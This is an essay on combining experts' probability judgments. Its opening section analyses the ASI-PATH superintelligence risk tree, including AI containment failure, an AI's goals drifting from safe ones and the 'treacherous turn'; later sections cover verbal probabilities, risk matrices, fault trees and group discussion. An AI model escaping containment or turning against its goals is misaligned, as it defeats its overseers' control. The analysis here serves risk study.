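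In ASI-PATH, however, the fourth and fifth nodes feed into an AND gate. On the most natural reading of the model, a catastrophe can happen only if people have already failed to give the AI safe goals. The case where they succeed but the AI later drifts from those goals adds nothing to the total, no matter how likely it is.

In the extreme case, convergence is complete and the starting values make no difference. If the chance that the shared values are unsafe is still the 0.5 from Goertzel's column, the AI ends up with unsafe goals half the time, whatever people did at the fourth node. Containment also fails half the time, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.25 instead of 0.1. This isn't Goertzel's estimate, and he may not believe in complete convergence. But Baum and colleagues enter the belief in convergence as a reason for optimism, when following it through could more than double the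 estimated risk.

An OR gate would fix the diagram by separating two paths, "bad goals that stay bad" and "good goals that turn bad." Someone with Bostrom's view would give the second path a probability close to zero, because an AI that protects its goals would protect good ones too. Without that gate, a structural difference between the two men looks like a difference in belief at the fifth node, 0.95 against 0.5, and the average, 0.725, does not show that a path is missing.

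### Finding where two people part ways

Baum and colleagues would probably not be too troubled by this, because they say there is more to learn from the details of the analysis than from the final numbers. Bostrom's total of 51% is about five times Goertzel's 10%. The totals alone don't show where the two disagree, but the tree lets us divide that ratio among the nodes. Containment contributes a factor of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, the AI's own choice of goals 1.9, and people's attempts to give it safe goals 2.25. On these figures, another hour of argument about how hard human values are to learn would do more to bring the two together than an hour about treacherous turns.

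Baum and colleagues also use the tree to examine confinement, or cutting an AI off from the outside world. Bostrom has favoured strong confinement, even proposing that the scientists on a single international project be physically isolated. Goertzel thinks an open project would be safer, because an AI that deals with many human minds is less likely to go in a bad direction. Baum and colleagues trace this disagreement to two nodes. Strong confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but it may also give the AI less chance to learn what people value.

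They don't estimate the size of either effect, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose confinement lowers the probability of a containment failure (the third node) by 0.1 and doesn't change the fifth node. On Bostrom's figures, the product of the third and fourth nodes starts at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Confinement lowers it to at most 0.5, even if people are then certain to fail at giving the AI safe goals (the fourth node), so it always helps. On Goertzel's figures, the product starts at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and confinement increases the risk if it raises the fourth node from 0.4 to above 0.5.

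Two people could therefore agree completely about what confinement does and still disagree about whether to use it. Averaging hides this disagreement, which the model makes visible. With the averaged nodes, confinement helps as long as the fourth node stays below about 0.79, a threshold that matches neither man's figures.

### When the experts hold different causal pictures

Some elicitation specialists would rather not average in such cases. The engineer M. Granger Morgan says in his lecture slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgments. If the experts use very different underlying models of the science, he warns, the combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's view. David Keith, who had interviewed climate scientists with Morgan, argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that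 the share of experts who hold a view does not measure the probability that the view is correct.

The way panels recruit strengthens Keith's point. Morgan explains that the organisers of an elicitation usually want every major school of thought in the room, rather than the representative sample a pollster would want. On the figures above, one follower of Bostrom and one of Goertzel would give an average total of 0.31, while nine of one and one of the other would give 0.47, only because different people were invited.

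Morgan also says that one should definitely not combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, in which the output doesn't rise in proportion to the input. For example, if one expert expects floodwater to rise 2 metres and another expects 4, the average is 3, and a 3.2-metre wall seems high enough, even though the second expert expects the water to come over it. For a single input, though, Morgan's rule seems too strict. If the analyst keeps both possibilities and gives each half the weight, the result is a 50% chance of overflow, the same as if each expert had run the model and the analyst had averaged their results. The problem returns when there are several inputs and the analyst combines the experts' views on each one separately, as Clara and Dev's panel did.

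Averaging still has a use, because someone has to decide what to do about the cellar, and a range may not be enough to decide on. Clemen and Winkler (1999), who discuss methods for combining experts' distributions in risk analysis, say that the reason for consulting several experts is to get as much information as possible. Leaving one out because of an unusual causal picture would throw information away. If the analyst doesn't average the answers, readers of the report may well do so themselves, with less care.

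*Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, covers alternatives to the ordinary average, including multiplicative methods. For a chain of AND gates, the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product) gives the same result whether it is taken at each node or on the final answers. Clara and Dev's geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 at both nodes, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the flood probability they both believe. Bostrom and Goertzel's combined estimate is 0.23 either way. But the geometric mean of Clara and Dev's probabilities that the water stays out is also 0.3 at each node, and 0.3 and 0.3 don't add up to 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.5 at each node, which brings the flood probability back to 0.25.

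Reporting a range at every node is no better. Clara and Dev's answers run from 0.1 to 0.9 at both nodes, so the product could be anything from 0.01 to 0.81, even though each surveyor's own answers multiply to 0.09. To preserve the disagreement, the analyst has to run each member's set of answers through the whole model separately and compare the totals. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river rehabilitation, similarly suggests that large differences between experts may reflect schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse separately how each school affects the assessment.

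Often that is enough to decide what to do. Baum and colleagues remark that even a 0.1 chance of a major catastrophe could justify extensive regulation, so for that decision it makes little difference whether the figure is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. But the separate figures can support opposite choices about confinement. The decision-maker then has to judge which expert understands the causes better, and averaging the nodes means making that judgment without disclosing it.

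Morgan describes how John Evans and colleagues asked health experts in 1994 about the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. They built probability trees in which the experts explicitly judged how likely each of several rival models was to describe the biology correctly. ASI-PATH could do the same with an early branch for whether the values of superintelligent minds converge, followed by different nodes on each side. Bostrom and Goertzel could each assign probabilities to the two sides, then answer the questions on both, including the side they think is wrong. The tree would still include only the rival models that somebody had thought of.

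## Experiments on how people read words, scales and diagrams

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. About twenty specialists had worked on the text before it went to the Board of National Estimates and a committee of the agencies. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds that meant. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

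Kent was more shaken that the board's members had misunderstood each other than that they had misled their readers. This was the 29th estimate in the series, and he wondered whether they had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones too.

The surveyors in the cellar had misunderstood a question, while the board's problem was the wording of its answer. Its members apparently held beliefs up to 60 points apart about the same event, and "serious possibility" was vague enough to fit all of them. If each had first written down a number, they would have quickly noticed the disagreement. Kent suspected that writers choose such phrases partly to escape responsibility for an estimate. A committee that has to approve a common text has another reason to use them, since a member who puts the probability at 20% and one who puts it at 80% can both sign.

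In a 2002 classification for ecologists, Regan, Colyvan and Burgman call this linguistic uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the facts. The planner could not have learned what "serious" meant from more reports on Soviet tanks. The kinds of linguistic uncertainty they list include vagueness, where a word has borderline cases ("serious"), ambiguity, where it has more than one meaning ("fails"), context dependence, where its meaning changes with the setting, and underspecificity, where a statement is less precise than it needs to be.

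### How far people differ over a word

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the article printed after Kent's, reports a survey on the same problem of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts rated the chances each of 41 expressions conveyed, out of 100 and in steps of ten. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers came within ten points of the most common one. Sixteen expressions met this standard, including "probably", for which 90% of analysts gave answers close to 75. For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts were close to the most common answer, 60, and the answers had two peaks.

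"Possibly" also failed. The most common answer was 50, but that figure is hard to interpret because Wark recorded the mean when people marked several numbers. Kent thought "possible" could cover anything from 10 to 90, so Wark would have recorded his answer as 50, the same as for someone who meant even odds.

According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Mosteller and Youtz later combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement between populations on most of them, "possible" being the exception. Populations can agree on average even when their members don't. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of 24 studies in which people put numbers on such terms, reports averages of 84% for "very likely" and 10% for "rare", with large variation both within and between studies. For "likely", *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*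 (2026) cites a mean of 72% from a 1967 study and a range of 55% to 85% for the middle half of the answers in a 1982 study. In a recent experiment, *Words or Numbers?* (2025), the standard deviation for each phrase was between 11 and 17 percentage points.

For a panel, the spread between individuals matters more than the average answer. If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, two people picked at random will differ by about 17 points on average over the meaning of a single word, even though they may hold the same belief about the pump.

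In principle, the organisers could learn how each member uses the words and translate. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews suggesting that each person uses the words consistently, even where people differ from one another, but also studies that dispute this because interpretation depends on context. The psychologists Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and their colleagues did much of the research on this. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises a 1986 study by Wallsten's group in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common. Other researchers held base rates constant and found that people also took the words to mean a higher probability when the consequences were worse.

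This makes it harder to separate how people read a probability word from what they already believe about the event, because the reading partly reflects the belief. If a colleague writes that a power cut is "likely", a member who thinks power cuts are common will take the word to mean a higher figure than a member who thinks they are rare.

### Numbers beside the words

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and the lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take 5. The chart had no phrase for an event with a 15% chance, since "probably not" started at 20%. Some offices pinned the chart to the wall. Other colleagues laughed at it, and some objected on principle that it gave language what one of them called "a bogus precision". Kent gave up trying to have it printed in the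 back of every estimate.

Other organisations have since adopted different official scales. In US intelligence, "likely" means 55–80%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three more scales, on which the word means 60–90% at NATO, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. A probability of 58% is therefore "likely" only on the US scale, and a probability of 95% only on the IPCC scale. A panel recruited from all four would need to agree on a scale before it started.

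Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale by showing people sentences from its reports and asking what probability the authors meant. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gives the results of one of these studies. Without any numbers, readers' best estimates fell in the official range 21% of the time. A separate table of the ranges didn't help (19%), but printing the range in brackets after the word raised the figure to 30%. On average, readers put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, while the IPCC defines them as below 33% and above 66%. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that some answers reversed the order of the terms. Interpretations also correlated with readers' beliefs about climate change, so some readers may have been reporting what they thought of the claim instead of what the authors meant.

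The IPCC scale is confusing in itself, because "likely" officially includes everything that is "very likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 people, mostly Australians, and showed each of them eight statements from intelligence reports in one of four formats. For each statement, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers had in mind.

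| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range on hovering over them | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The researchers calculated overlap by dividing the width the two ranges share by the total width they cover. If a reader gives 1–15% where the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, or about 53%.

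The table failed largely because people didn't open it. Only 47% of those who had the link clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two statements in eight. A panel that defines its terms in an appendix should probably expect something similar. Even in the most successful format, 18% of the best estimates lay outside a range printed in the same sentence. Best estimates varied more for the negative terms than for the positive ones, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". The participants were members of the public, so experts who use a scale every week might do better. But Wintle and colleagues cite a study of weather forecasters who were trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, and their answers varied just as much when the context changed.

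The simplest solution is to ask the panel for numbers, as Delphi and the IDEA protocol do. The usual objection is that a number looks more exact than the judgment behind it. Kent's own first chart had eleven grades, and he dropped it because the evidence never justified such fine distinctions. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures such as "1/10" to its phrases between 2004 and 2011. Its members resisted at first because they feared readers would think somebody had measured the probabilities, but they got used to it. This account comes from the man who introduced the figures, so it is not an independent test. IDEA partly addresses the objection by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values, which lets a member who is very unsure give a wide interval.

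Numbers make only the answer precise, though. The surveyors had all written numbers.

### The same hazard in different cells

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other. *Risk Matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) shows a typical one with five likelihoods, from "rare" to "almost certain", and five consequences, from "insignificant" to "catastrophic". Each of the 25 cells has a rating from low to extreme.

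*Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examined how people use risk matrices to rate the hazards of public leisure activities, including travel. It found that different assessors may give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still vary widely after lengthy reflection and learning. This suggests that the variation does not come from haste or unfamiliarity.

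One likely cause is that inspectors must enter a single consequence on the grid, though most hazards have several. Suppose three inspectors use Pickering and Cowley's matrix to rate "slipping on the cellar stairs". They agree that people often slip and need a plaster, that now and then somebody needs a doctor, and that very occasionally somebody dies. The inspector who has the usual slip in mind enters "likely" and "minor", which gives a rating of high. The one who thinks of the doctor enters "unlikely" and "moderate", which gives medium, and the one who thinks of the death enters "rare" and "catastrophic", which gives high again. The inspectors hold the same beliefs but choose three different cells. If the organisers record only the ratings, they will see two inspectors agreeing and one dissenting, although all three were thinking of different accidents. Asking for a separate likelihood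 for each level of consequence would remove this ambiguity, but inspectors would have to answer five questions instead of one.

Dividing a scale into bands can also misorder risks and hide disagreement. Pickering and Cowley put both sides of their matrix on a scale from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, and multiply likelihood by consequence to get the risk. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.1 and a consequence of 0.5 has a risk of 0.05 and is rated medium. Another, with a likelihood of 0.05 and a consequence of 0.65, has a risk of about 0.03 but is rated high, so a manager who followed the ratings would deal with the smaller risk first. On the same scale, two members who put a likelihood at 0.01 and 0.19 would both tick "rare", which would hide their nineteenfold disagreement, while two others who nearly agreed, at 0.19 and 0.21, would tick different boxes.

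Pickering and Cowley add that assessors sometimes decide on the rating they want, then adjust the likelihood or the consequence until the matrix gives it. A likelihood chosen this way does not reflect how likely the assessor thinks the outcome is. Severity may also distort matrices by changing how people interpret probability words. If "unlikely" suggests a higher chance for a death than for a bruise, severity has affected the likelihood before the matrix combines the two.

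Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and they say there has been little scientific study of whether matrices improve decisions. They would rather people spent less time rating the hazard and more time controlling it. That seems right for the cellar stairs, where all three inspectors would presumably fit a handrail. Their advice is less helpful when the owner can't afford all the controls.

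### The clarity test

The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a check on the question itself, which he called the clarity test. An event passes if a clairvoyant who knows the whole future could say whether it happened without interpreting the question or asking what it meant. If not, the event needs a better definition.

The title of the 1951 estimate refers to an "invasion", but its key judgment refers to an "attack". Given the node "attack on Yugoslavia in 1951", the clairvoyant would need to know whether a night raid by Bulgarian border guards counts, whether a rebellion counts if Moscow arms it but sends no troops, and whether the year starts in January or in March, when the estimate came out. A board member who counted border raids could reasonably have said 80% while a colleague who pictured tanks in Belgrade said 20%. Kent doesn't say whether any of the board's spread arose this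 way, but the wording allowed it.

A version that passes might read: "Between 1 April and 31 December 1951, at least 5,000 uniformed soldiers of the Soviet Union, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria or Albania enter Yugoslavia without its government's consent and stay for 48 hours or more." The clairvoyant can now answer yes or no. The threshold of 5,000 is arbitrary, and an incursion by 4,900 would also have worried the State Department. The board would have had to decide that this was the event its readers cared about, which is useful to discuss before anyone gives odds.

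A node's conditions also have to pass the clarity test, and they are easy to overlook, as the misread questions in the cyber-risk workshop suggest. Support for the test seems to come more from argument and practice than from experiments like those on probability words. The test also depends on somebody thinking of the awkward cases.

Even a perfect definition specifies only the event. Two board members could accept the long version and both say 40%, one because he thinks the Kremlin is waiting for the satellite armies to be ready, the other because he thinks it is waiting for the Americans to look too busy in Korea to respond. Their causal pictures would differ, as Ana's and Ben's did, and the clarity test doesn't address that difference.

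The clairvoyant test also doesn't fit well with the conditional questions that would reveal the difference, like the one about a new pump that separated Ana and Ben. If the owner never buys the pump, a clairvoyant who watches the whole year can't report what it would have done. The panel can still define "new pump" and "shutdown" precisely, but it has to judge how one would affect the other.

### Branches missing from a tree

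A diagram gives people a causal picture as well as labels, and they may adopt that picture. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a tree of reasons why a car won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions and results. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The experimenters removed three of the named branches for two other groups without telling them, but the instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

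| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The students should have counted the causes whose branches were removed under "all other problems", raising its share to 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%. They gave it 14% and spread most of the missing share over the battery, the fuel and the engine. The 26 students whose tree lacked those three branches instead put 22.7% under "all other problems", when the correct share was 61.1%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures less likely overall.

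The experimenters repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Mechanics given the pruned tree put 21.5% under "other" when they should have put 44.1%, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the removed branches' share to "other", while students with the same pruned tree moved only 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference from the students may be due to chance, and the mechanics still missed more than half of the share they should have moved.

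The correct figures depend on the assumption that the full tree shows what people really think. This is doubtful, because naming a branch may inflate people's estimate for it, just as removing the branch shrinks that estimate. The experiment does establish that similar people give quite different estimates depending on which branches someone else has drawn.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Roughly, people may not think of a cause they can't see, they may stretch a remaining branch to cover it, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Panellists who stretch a branch are reading it differently, and a tighter definition would help. Trusting the diagram is not unreasonable, since organisers have usually worked hard on it, but they could tell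 the panel plainly which parts they are unsure about. A cause that nobody thinks of needs a different remedy, because neither a definition nor a warning will bring it to mind.

A panel that receives a finished risk model is worse off than the students in one respect, because many models have no box for other causes. An OR gate without one gives every unlisted cause a probability of zero, though an AND gate doesn't need one. The missing box also makes the members' views look more alike than they are. If Ben sees a tree with a pump and no night operator, he may think only about pumps from then on, rather than object or stretch a label to cover the operator. The organisers would then record an agreement about causes that their own diagram had helped to produce.

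Asking each member for a list of causes before showing anyone the tree would take little effort. A mechanic who has just listed theft will presumably notice that the tree has no branch for it.

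## Experiments on group discussion and structured procedures

A mechanic who has thought of theft still has to tell the rest of the panel. Open discussion gives him the chance, because he isn't limited to the boxes on a diagram. Psychologists have tested how well groups use that chance by giving each member some facts the others lack and checking whether those facts affect the group's decision.

### Seven facts for A and four for B

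Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain the problem with a small example. Three people have to choose between A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favour A and four favour B. Anyone who knew all eleven would choose A, but none of the three people knows them all.

| | Member X | Member Y | Member Z | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
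| Facts for A that everyone knows | a1 | a1 | a1 | 1 |
| Facts for A that only this member knows | a2, a3 | a4, a5 | a6, a7 | 6 |
| Facts for B, which everyone knows | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 |
| Balance of A to B | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 7 to 4 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile because the members can see which option is better only when they combine their facts. Each member prefers B by four facts to three. If they filled in a form before sharing those facts, the organisers would see perfect agreement, as they would with the two people who each knew that a different horse had lost the race.

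Discussion could correct this, but a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a fact comes up is then 1 − (1 − p)³ if all three members know it and p if only one does. If p is 0.3, these probabilities are 66% and 30%. On average, the group will hear 4 × 0.66 = 2.6 facts for B and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.5 for A, so the conversation will sound evenly balanced.

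An attentive listener could still get the right answer, because everyone already knows the facts for B, while discussion can reveal new facts for A. X starts with three facts for A and has probability p = 0.3 of hearing each of the four that Y and Z hold. On average, X ends up with 3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2 facts for A, slightly more than the four for B. This works only if p is above 0.25, and people who favour B may well mention facts for A less often than that. Stasser and Titus suggest that this is because we more easily remember what supports our own view and because others expect us to argue for it.

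In the experiment, groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. Some students read everything about all three. Others read only two of A's good points and all four of his bad ones, but the members of each group had all the information between them. In one version the partial descriptions made B look best to everybody, and in another they favoured B for half the group and C for the other half. The experimenters warned everyone that the other members might have different information.

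| What the students read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Part, favouring B for two members and C for two | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Only seven of the 38 groups with partial information chose A, compared with 15 of the 18 with full information, so the odds of choosing A were about 22 times as high for a fully informed group. Discussion seems to have made things slightly worse in the partially informed groups, which were the ones that needed it. Afterwards their members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but not significantly more of his bad points.

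Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to make the groups split between B and C dig deeper and do better, but it didn't. The seven groups that found A each happened to have at least two members who already favoured him. Across all the conditions, 31 groups started with at least three members behind the same candidate, and 30 of them chose that candidate. This is a caution for the IDEA protocol, whose facilitator uses contrasting answers to start the discussion. A contrast between B and C gets people talking, but they may discuss only those two candidates.

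"Best" here means only that more facts favour A, according to ratings from a separate sample of students. A third of the students who read everything initially preferred somebody else, so they may have had different ideas of what makes a good president. Some apparent failures to share facts could therefore be differences in how people read the question. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this by attaching a rating to each characteristic and paying people for choosing the best candidate. Participants' preferences became much more alike, but their groups still found the best candidate less often than by guessing.

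### Whether longer discussions help

These results suggest that people who are free to raise anything may still spend the time on what everyone already knows, rather than on what the model leaves out. That weakens the simplest argument for unstructured discussion. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all their members already knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that not everyone knew.

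The Psychologist reports a meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch of 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Groups spent most of their time discussing information that members already had in common, and those that shared unique information tended to make better decisions. Groups that talked more tended to share less unique information, but this is a correlation, and a group may talk for longer because it is not making progress.

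A separate meta-analysis of 45 effects from 20 publications also found that groups favour shared information, but less than the researchers had expected. The bias was smaller when groups had under 30 minutes and when they had few options. This is somewhat reassuring for organisers who can spare only five minutes for each node, but it may not apply to their panels. Laboratory groups usually get the relevant facts on paper, while a panel member may need most of the five minutes to remember what she knows about pumps.

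Sharing every fact may not be enough either. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) presents a model, based on more than 25 years of such research, that separates how a group discusses information from how its members process it. Either can be too superficial or too biased. A member who settled on B before the meeting may hear all seven facts for A and still give less weight to the ones they first heard there. Written rationales should help with the discussion, but they can't make members reconsider their views.

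### Giving the discussion some structure

Groups can bring out more facts by making somebody responsible for them. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared free discussion with an advocacy procedure in *Information sampling and group decision making*. The advocacy groups raised more of both the shared and the unshared information. Raising more of both can be enough, even if it doesn't seem to correct the imbalance, because only the unshared facts teach anybody anything in the example with X, Y and Z. If p goes from 0.2 to 0.4, X's average count for A goes from 3.8 to 4.6, which should change X's mind.

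Groups with a devil's advocate, whose job is to attack the favoured option, have also made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They had more personal friction too, and the benefit may shrink when the profile is harder to uncover.

Classic Delphi would do badly with the hidden profile in the example. All three members would write "B", the organisers would report that everyone agreed, and nobody would have a reason to change in the next round because the feedback would contain no facts. A version of Delphi that circulates reasons could show a2 to a7 to everybody without anyone having to speak up. A nominal group, in which members write down their ideas alone and take turns reading them out before the discussion starts, could also reveal them. These are deductions from the example, and real panel members may write only "B seems stronger".

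Which procedure looks best also depends on what the experimenter measures. The Delphi panel that unanimously picks B would score perfectly on agreement and probably fairly well on satisfaction, since nobody has lost an argument, but it would score zero on accuracy. Even an accurate answer wouldn't prove that the members understood one another, because misreadings can cancel out. To test understanding, the experimenter would have to ask each member what they thought the question meant. Stasser and Titus did part of this by asking people what they remembered, but recall shows which facts people retained and little about how they understood the choice.

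### An aircraft Australia had never flown

The IDEA protocol should help catch both unshared facts and misreadings, because its discussion covers the meaning of each question as well as the evidence. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, tried it with the Australian Department of Defence. The department planned to buy an aircraft, given the pseudonym Skua in the paper, and wanted to know how many it could expect to lose. Australian forces had never flown it, so the panel started from a foreign air force's losses and judged how differences in factors such as weather and crew experience would change them.

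Nobody knows the answers to those 17 questions. The organisers mixed in 15 test questions whose answers they could look up, and later dropped one that duplicated another. The experts gave the protocol's usual three estimates and also said how sure they were that the truth lay between their lowest and highest values. The analysts then stretched every interval to a common confidence of 90%. If someone was 60% sure of a range from 8 to 12, with a best estimate of 10, the range became 7 to 13, since 90/60 = 1.5.

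On average, the experts' 90% intervals contained the true answer to five of the 14 test questions, or 36%. A well-calibrated expert's intervals should have contained it for about 13. Neither years of experience nor the experts' ratings of their own expertise seemed to predict who did better, though with so few people only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

The simple average of the experts' distributions did far better. Before any discussion, its 90% intervals contained 13 of the 14 answers, largely because they were about twice as wide as the individual experts' intervals. If one expert's 90% interval is 7 to 13 and another's is 20 to 30, their combined interval runs from about 7 to 29, which includes an answer of 17 that both experts' intervals miss.

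After a workshop discussion, the experts gave second estimates in private. Eight of the nine whose answers counted improved their calibration, with a median gain of 18 percentage points, and seven moved their best estimates closer to the truth. Six still failed the usual statistical test of accuracy. The group's intervals, which had almost no room to improve, still contained 13 answers, and its best estimates got slightly closer to the truth. When the analysts gave more weight to the experts who had done well on the test questions, the weighted averages scored lower after the discussion than before, mainly because they became less precise.

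A decision-maker who only wanted a well-calibrated average could therefore have got most of the benefit by emailing a spreadsheet to nine people. Hemming and colleagues stress how easy that step was. But the discussion also produced a record of more than 207 factors that might raise or lower the losses, about twelve for each question about the Skua, which a spreadsheet of numbers would not have included. The group's intervals on the Skua questions also became narrower. That is good if the members had learned something and bad if they had only grown more confident, but nobody can check which happened until the aircraft have flown for years.

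### New evidence or a better reading

Misreadings occurred at every stage of this study. The organisers had told the experts not to look up the references for the test questions, but the questionnaire contained links to them, and some experts thought the links were recommended reading. Eleven of the 20 experts had looked up or already knew at least one answer. The analysts excluded them from the scoring, leaving nine.

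The questions also caused confusion. The first ten test questions asked for ratios, and some experts may have been unsure whether to give A relative to B or B relative to A. Suppose the true ratio is 2 and an expert correctly believes that it lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If she gives the inverse ratio by mistake, her interval is 0.4 to 0.67, which excludes 2. For the second round, the organisers asked for numbers of events instead, so an expert with the same belief would give an interval that contains the answer.

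With 14 questions, each extra hit adds about seven percentage points. Two or three corrected ratios would add 14 to 21 points, about what the median expert gained. Clearing up confusion over the ratios could explain the whole improvement, or hardly any of it if few experts had mixed them up. The experts had also seen each other's estimates on a graph and heard each other's evidence. No comparison group got only the clearer wording or only the graph.

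The misreadings may have helped the group's first-round score. Inverted ratios spread out the answers, which makes the combined interval wider and more likely to contain the truth. The average may therefore have been well calibrated partly because people had answered different questions.

The misreadings are easier to see in the questions about the Skua. Some of the questions turned out to have several meanings, which the panel cleared up before the second round. One had two equally valid interpretations, so the organisers split it in two and collected an answer for each. This must have been an improvement, but its size can't be measured without known answers.

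Separating the two kinds of gain would require a record of how each expert understood each question before and after the discussion. *Communicating About Analysis* (Fischhoff, 2011) describes two methods survey researchers use. In a cognitive interview, people similar to the intended users think aloud while they work through a form, and they often interpret it in ways its designer never imagined. In a manipulation check, users report how they interpreted selected items. Fischhoff recommends both methods to intelligence analysts who can communicate with their clients only through standard forms. Such forms can leave "an illusion of understanding" because nobody can ask for clarification.

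A panel could run a manipulation check in the first round by asking under each estimate, "What did you take this question to mean?" The analysts could then compare the experts who changed their interpretation of the question with those who changed only their numbers. With nine experts the comparison would be rough, but it would still identify the one who had inverted the ratio.

### Simulated risk workshops

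Harten, Meyer and Bellora-Bienengräber (2022), in *Talking about the likelihood of risks*, simulated thousands of workshops on a computer. In each one, nine participants, called agents, must decide whether a company faces a high or a low risk, such as the failure of a new product. Researchers can rerun a simulated workshop with a longer discussion to see whether the answers improve, which they can't do with the Skua workshop.

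A Bayesian network with 40 nodes represents the risk. The lowest level has 27 pieces of information, such as whether the company can adapt its existing machines. These feed into nine issues, such as production costs, then into three broader domains, and then into the overall risk. Each agent starts with some of these pieces, and together the agents hold all 27. An agent may also not know that an issue exists until another agent mentions it. In every round, one agent shares something and the others update their beliefs. The program can calculate the right answer from all 27 pieces and compare the group's decision with it.

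Under ideal conditions, where listeners fully accepted what an expert told them, nearly every group agreed on the right answer within 39 rounds, one for each of the 27 pieces, nine issues and three domains. Harten and colleagues then let listeners keep part of their earlier belief. An agent who gave some danger a 1% chance and heard an expert put it at 100% would move to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1, or about 90%. After 78 rounds, twice as many as before, only 84% of the groups had reached a correct consensus. Agents had to repeat themselves to be believed, and some groups stopped changing their beliefs without agreeing on the right answer.

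A real facilitator has to decide when to stop a discussion without knowing the right answer. Harten and colleagues tried stopping after one, five or ten consecutive "stable" rounds, in which the group's average assessment hardly moved. This took an average of 2, 18 and 34 rounds, respectively. Short discussions missed almost all the high risks because the agents didn't yet know which issues existed, and most of the information they held pointed to a low risk. As they heard of new issues without learning the details, they allowed for the chance that those details were bad and began to overestimate the low risks.

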